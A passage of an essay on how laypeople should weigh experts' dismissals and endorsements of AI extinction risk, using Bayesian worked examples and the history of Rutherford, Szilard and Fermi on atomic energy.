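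In this example, the experts dismiss a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second, or two-thirds. A ratio of 1 would mean that the experts were equally likely to dismiss the claim either way, so she would learn nothing from their dismissal.

Now suppose that supporting a startling claim makes an expert look foolish, so leading experts dismiss 170 of the 200 true claims. Of the 890 claims they dismiss, 170 are true, or about 19 per cent. Their dismissal now lowers her estimate by only one percentage point, although they are as eminent as before and sound just as certain.

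In that second case 81 per cent of the dismissed claims are false, so most claims specialists reject are still wrong. But 80 per cent of all the claims were false to begin with, so the specialists could have done nearly as well by rejecting claims at random. A long list of rejected claims that turned out to be false therefore doesn't show that rejection is good evidence. One also has to know how often specialists reject true claims.

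The fear of looking foolish would probably also deter some experts from supporting false claims. In the first example, experts take 160 claims seriously, of which 80 are true and 80 are false. If social pressure ends support for 50 of each, 30 of each are left.

| | True claims dismissed (of 200) | False claims dismissed (of 800) | Chance that a dismissed claim is true | Chance that a claim taken seriously is true |
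|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social pressure | 120 | 720 | 14% | 50% |
| Pressure reduces support for true claims only | 170 | 720 | 19% | 27% |
| Pressure reduces support for true and false claims equally | 170 | 770 | 18% | 50% |

When pressure against a view affects both support and dismissal, dismissal becomes less informative, but support remains as informative as it was. A layperson who knows that a field punishes people for defending a view should therefore give little weight to how many people reject it and more to the few who defend it anyway.

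A single dismissal has a small effect in these examples, but independent dismissals add up. If ten experts examined a claim separately and all dismissed it, her estimate would fall from 20 per cent to 0.4 per cent with the first example's probabilities. With the social penalty in the second example, it would fall only to 12 per cent. If the other nine had merely copied the first, as people do in an information cascade, all ten dismissals would count as one. The status argument is therefore a good one when many experts have examined a question separately and could easily have dissented. By Krueger's account, neither condition held for AI extinction risk in 2013.

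How much the experts' dismissal counts also depends on which claim they were dismissing. The AAAI's 2009 panel relied largely on slow progress in AI, so its opinion was decent evidence about timing and almost none about the danger itself. Evidence about timing goes out of date, so a layperson who lowered her estimate of the risk in 2009 because progress was slow should have raised it again when progress sped up, even if nobody on the panel had changed their mind about extinction.

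Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, and the numbers above are invented. But a layperson can still ask whether a particular critic would dismiss the danger even if it were real. If he probably would, she can set his dismissal aside and look at his reasons.

### Endorsements follow the same rule

Suppose a respected sceptic announces that he now believes the claim, and that such a change of mind has a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. It would happen for 60 of the 200 true claims and 80 of the 800 false ones. Sixty of those 140 claims are true, so the layperson's estimate should rise from 20 to 43 per cent.

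If a second sceptic changes his mind independently, her estimate should rise again, to 69 per cent, but it should stay at 43 per cent if he merely follows the first. Most real endorsers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were partly independent and partly influenced by others.

She should also count the sceptics who looked at the same evidence and did not change their minds. With these numbers, the probability that a sceptic remains unconvinced is 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. One convert and one independent sceptic who remains unconvinced would bring her probability for the claim to 37 per cent. People who cite Hinton's change of mind without mentioning that Yann LeCun did not change his are therefore slightly overstating their evidence.

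Anyone who says that experts' opinions have no value as evidence must disregard endorsements as well as dismissals, including the signatures of famous people on a statement. In their 2016 reply to Oren Etzioni, Allan Dafoe and Russell recalled an eminent physicist's mistaken dismissal of atomic energy and listed "luminaries" who had pointed to the risks of AI, including Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. The list was a fair answer to the claim that experts aren't worried. But a reader who took it as a reason to believe in the danger would also have to give some weight to the luminaries who disagreed.

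Someone can consistently give endorsements more weight than dismissals if experts have more to lose by endorsing the claim than by dismissing it. This was plausible in 2013, when Krueger's labmates looked at him as if he were mad. It is less plausible today, since more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a statement asking for the means to slow down. Among AI safety staff, doubters have more to lose, so a staff member who came to think the danger small would be a better witness than a professor who had always thought so.

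### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading expert on the atomic nucleus, mistakenly told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of extracting useful energy from atoms were "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought about it as he walked through London. Szilard (1968) recounted in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing a street when he realised that an element which gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. Less than twelve years later the United States used chain reactions in the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

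Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy may have been more careful than people remember. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as ruling it out only with present knowledge and "with the means at present at our disposal". Newspapers spread a cruder version. The Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), a brief New Zealand report, left out both qualifications and said that experiments had proved hopes for atomic energy to be moonshine. But in another record of the speech, Rutherford added that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value, which is much closer to what the newspapers reported.

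Rutherford had a good reason for part of this. Two of his colleagues at Cambridge had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released a great deal of energy. But only about one proton in 100 million split an atom, so the machine used far more energy than it produced. He was right about such machines, but his reason did not apply to neutrons, which have no electric charge and can therefore enter a nucleus without the nucleus repelling them. In January 1936 he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if anyone could find a way to make enough of them using little energy.

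He also gave a weaker reason, telling a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, answers this kind of argument by pointing out that engineers can arrange atoms in ways nature has not.

Szilard was only partly right. The reactions in his 1934 patent application would not have worked, and some relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist. The physicists he approached showed little enthusiasm. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he cancelled the withdrawal. A physicist who had dismissed Szilard's scheme in 1935 would have been right that it wouldn't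 work but wrong about the general idea, and a layperson would have struggled to see the difference.

Eminent physicists also disagreed. When reporters asked American scientists about Rutherford's moonshine remark, I. I. Rabi agreed with it, but Ernest Lawrence called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and said he would keep trying. At the 1935 Nobel ceremonies, Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted that scientists would learn to set off explosive chain reactions. A month later, Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical atomic energy seemed. A layperson would have found no expert consensus to defer to, so the story is a poor example of a whole field being wrong.

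It shows that an eminent person's dismissal can be wrong, but not how often this happens. Badash and colleagues also describe several alarming or exciting ideas about the atom that came to nothing. In 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested that the right detonator might set off a wave of disintegration that would turn the whole Earth into helium. Newspapers of the time claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. In 1922 another Cambridge scientist, Francis Aston, suggested that a reaction might detonate all the water on Earth at once, then called the possibility too remote to consider seriously. Aston's dismissal has held up so far, which is why hardly anyone tells stories about it. Someone who knows only the famous mistakes will think that experts make them far more often than they do.

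A historian could get a better estimate by collecting every startling prediction that speakers at the British Association discussed over fifty years, noting which they dismissed, and checking which came true. This would give a rough likelihood ratio for dismissal by eminent people. The ratio might not apply to AI, because a field that has often tested its ideas about a danger should judge that danger better than one that has only recently begun testing them.

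Albert Einstein's part in the story is a better guide to how a layperson should treat a change of mind. In December 1934 a newspaper reported that he had "spiked" the hope of atomic energy. In August 1939 he signed a letter to President Roosevelt that warned of German research on nuclear weapons. Szilard had proposed and drafted the letter, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, but Einstein could follow the physics and would probably have refused to sign if he had found a mistake in it. His signature was thus some evidence for the claim as well as a way of getting the president's attention.

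Szilard said he also chose Einstein because, unlike most scientists, Einstein wasn't afraid of making a fool of himself. Such a person makes a good witness whichever side he takes, because he cares less what his colleagues will think. But he can still be wrong when everyone lacks a crucial fact, as Einstein was four years before the discovery of fission.

### Explaining why people believe it

Some critics explain why people believe in the danger instead of giving a reason to think them wrong. One explanation is that believers have built their lives on being clever and fear for their status if they meet something cleverer. Another is that the fear resembles a religion, with an all-powerful being, a day of judgement and a small group who saw it coming. Believers offer similar explanations of their critics' views. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, suggests that superintelligence threatens the self-worth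 of the researchers who deny it.

Any of these explanations could be correct and the danger could still be real. Early warnings about the atom also sounded like myth or fiction. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington wondered whether people would use atomic energy for the good of humanity or "for its suicide". H. G. Wells had already put atomic bombs in a novel, which Szilard read in 1932 and took for fiction. The idea that all the water on Earth might explode sounded at least as apocalyptic, so nobody could have told the real danger from the imaginary one by how much each sounded like a story about the end of the world.

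Psychology does matter when a layperson is relying on someone's word. Suppose the layperson whose estimate rose to 43 per cent after the convert changed his mind now learns that one in five people like him would endorse the claim whatever the evidence, because it meets an emotional need. The probability that he would endorse it is then 0.44 if the claim is true and 0.28 if it is false, and her estimate should fall to 28 per cent. If all such people would endorse it regardless, his endorsement would be equally likely whether the claim was true or false, so she should return to her original 20 per cent but go no lower. Critics who use the believers' anxieties to argue that the danger is probably imaginary mistakenly treat an unreliable endorsement as evidence against the claim.

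To weaken people's testimony by attributing their belief in AI extinction risk to a psychological need, a critic must have evidence that they have that need and that it would lead them to believe the claim even if it were false. A plausible explanation isn't enough. Status anxiety, for example, is a poor explanation of Hinton's worry, since he was presumably just as clever during the decades when he wasn't worried.

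For an expert's motives to matter, the layperson must also be relying on the expert's word. A mathematician may publish a proof out of vanity, but anyone who can follow the proof has no need to ask about his motives. Hardwig similarly allows a layperson to reject an expert's opinion if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He thinks such charges matter less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments. A layperson can therefore reasonably ask about a researcher's motives when he tells her that the chance of extinction is 30 per cent but gives no argument. It is less reasonable for an AI researcher to answer a colleague's argument about shutdown by discussing the colleague's upbringing.

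People on both sides of the public debate give reasons that others can examine. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, and found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both thought human extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

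Koçak and colleagues also found that, across all the AI topics they studied, pessimistic conclusions came with slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average. The extra premises don't make the pessimists' arguments better, since an argument that needs all its premises becomes less secure with each one added. The podcast's guests are not a fair sample of experts, and the language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of the conclusions. The researchers make no claim about why the guests argue as they do, so status anxiety could still be part of the reason. But a critic who suspects it can dispute the forecasts without first establishing the guests' motives.

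### When a small chance deserves attention

Even a good status argument only lowers the probability of the claim. Whether the remaining probability deserves attention is a separate question, which Rabi raised with Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, early in 1939. Szilard worried that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and wanted physicists to keep their work on it secret from Germany. When Rabi passed this on, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard asked him what he meant, and he said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi, who had sided with Rutherford in 1933, replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

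Fermi called Szilard's idea "nuts", which makes it sound not worth discussing, but when Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi gave it a ten percent chance. A fairly worried AI researcher gives extinction the same odds. A critic who calls the danger from AI "preposterous" or "science fiction" might mean one chance in ten or one in a billion, and laypeople should ask which.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* uses this conversation to argue that experts' first reactions to radical ideas are unreliable. It accepts that a sufficiently remote possibility would not be worth worrying about. That is a sensible reading, but the website oversimplifies what happened next. It has Fermi reconsidering after Rabi's reply and losing the argument about secrecy. In Szilard's recollection, he and Fermi went on disagreeing, and Fermi got his way that spring. Fermi had agreed to delay publication, but when a French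 team published similar results, he insisted that there was no longer any point in waiting, and the Columbia University physicists published theirs.

Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. A person can forecast cautiously, as Fermi did, and still take precautions, as Szilard did. For example, a structural engineer may expect that a bridge will never carry its maximum load and still design it to bear more.

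Finding out more also took little money or time. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium. Columbia let him run experiments for only three months, and he thought this might be because the idea was "a little too fantastic to be entirely respectable". He and a colleague, Walter Zinn, needed one afternoon to see the neutrons that would make a chain reaction possible. The experiment would have been worth doing even if the chance of success had been 1 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent Fermi estimated.

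Someone who wants to rule out even cheap research on AI extinction risk therefore needs a very low probability, which is hard to justify from the opinions of eminent people. Andrew Ng's estimate is one in 10 million. For experts' dismissal to bring a layperson from 20 per cent down to that figure, it would have to be 2.5 million times as likely if the danger were false as if it were real. The experts could therefore miss a real danger at most once in 2.5 million times. One mistake by Rutherford is too little evidence to estimate how often experts err, but it makes such accuracy hard to believe. Ng may have better reasons for his figure, such as his comparison with aviation, but those reasons would have to justify nearly all of the reduction from 20 per cent.

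Larger demands, such as a ban on superintelligence, need more justification than a risk that is hard to rule out. A ban could delay medical discoveries and would require countries that distrust each other to cooperate, so the case for it depends heavily on whether the probability of extinction is 14 per cent or 0.4 per cent. It also depends on whether the ban would work. A 10 per cent risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a 1 per cent risk that a few more researchers could halve.
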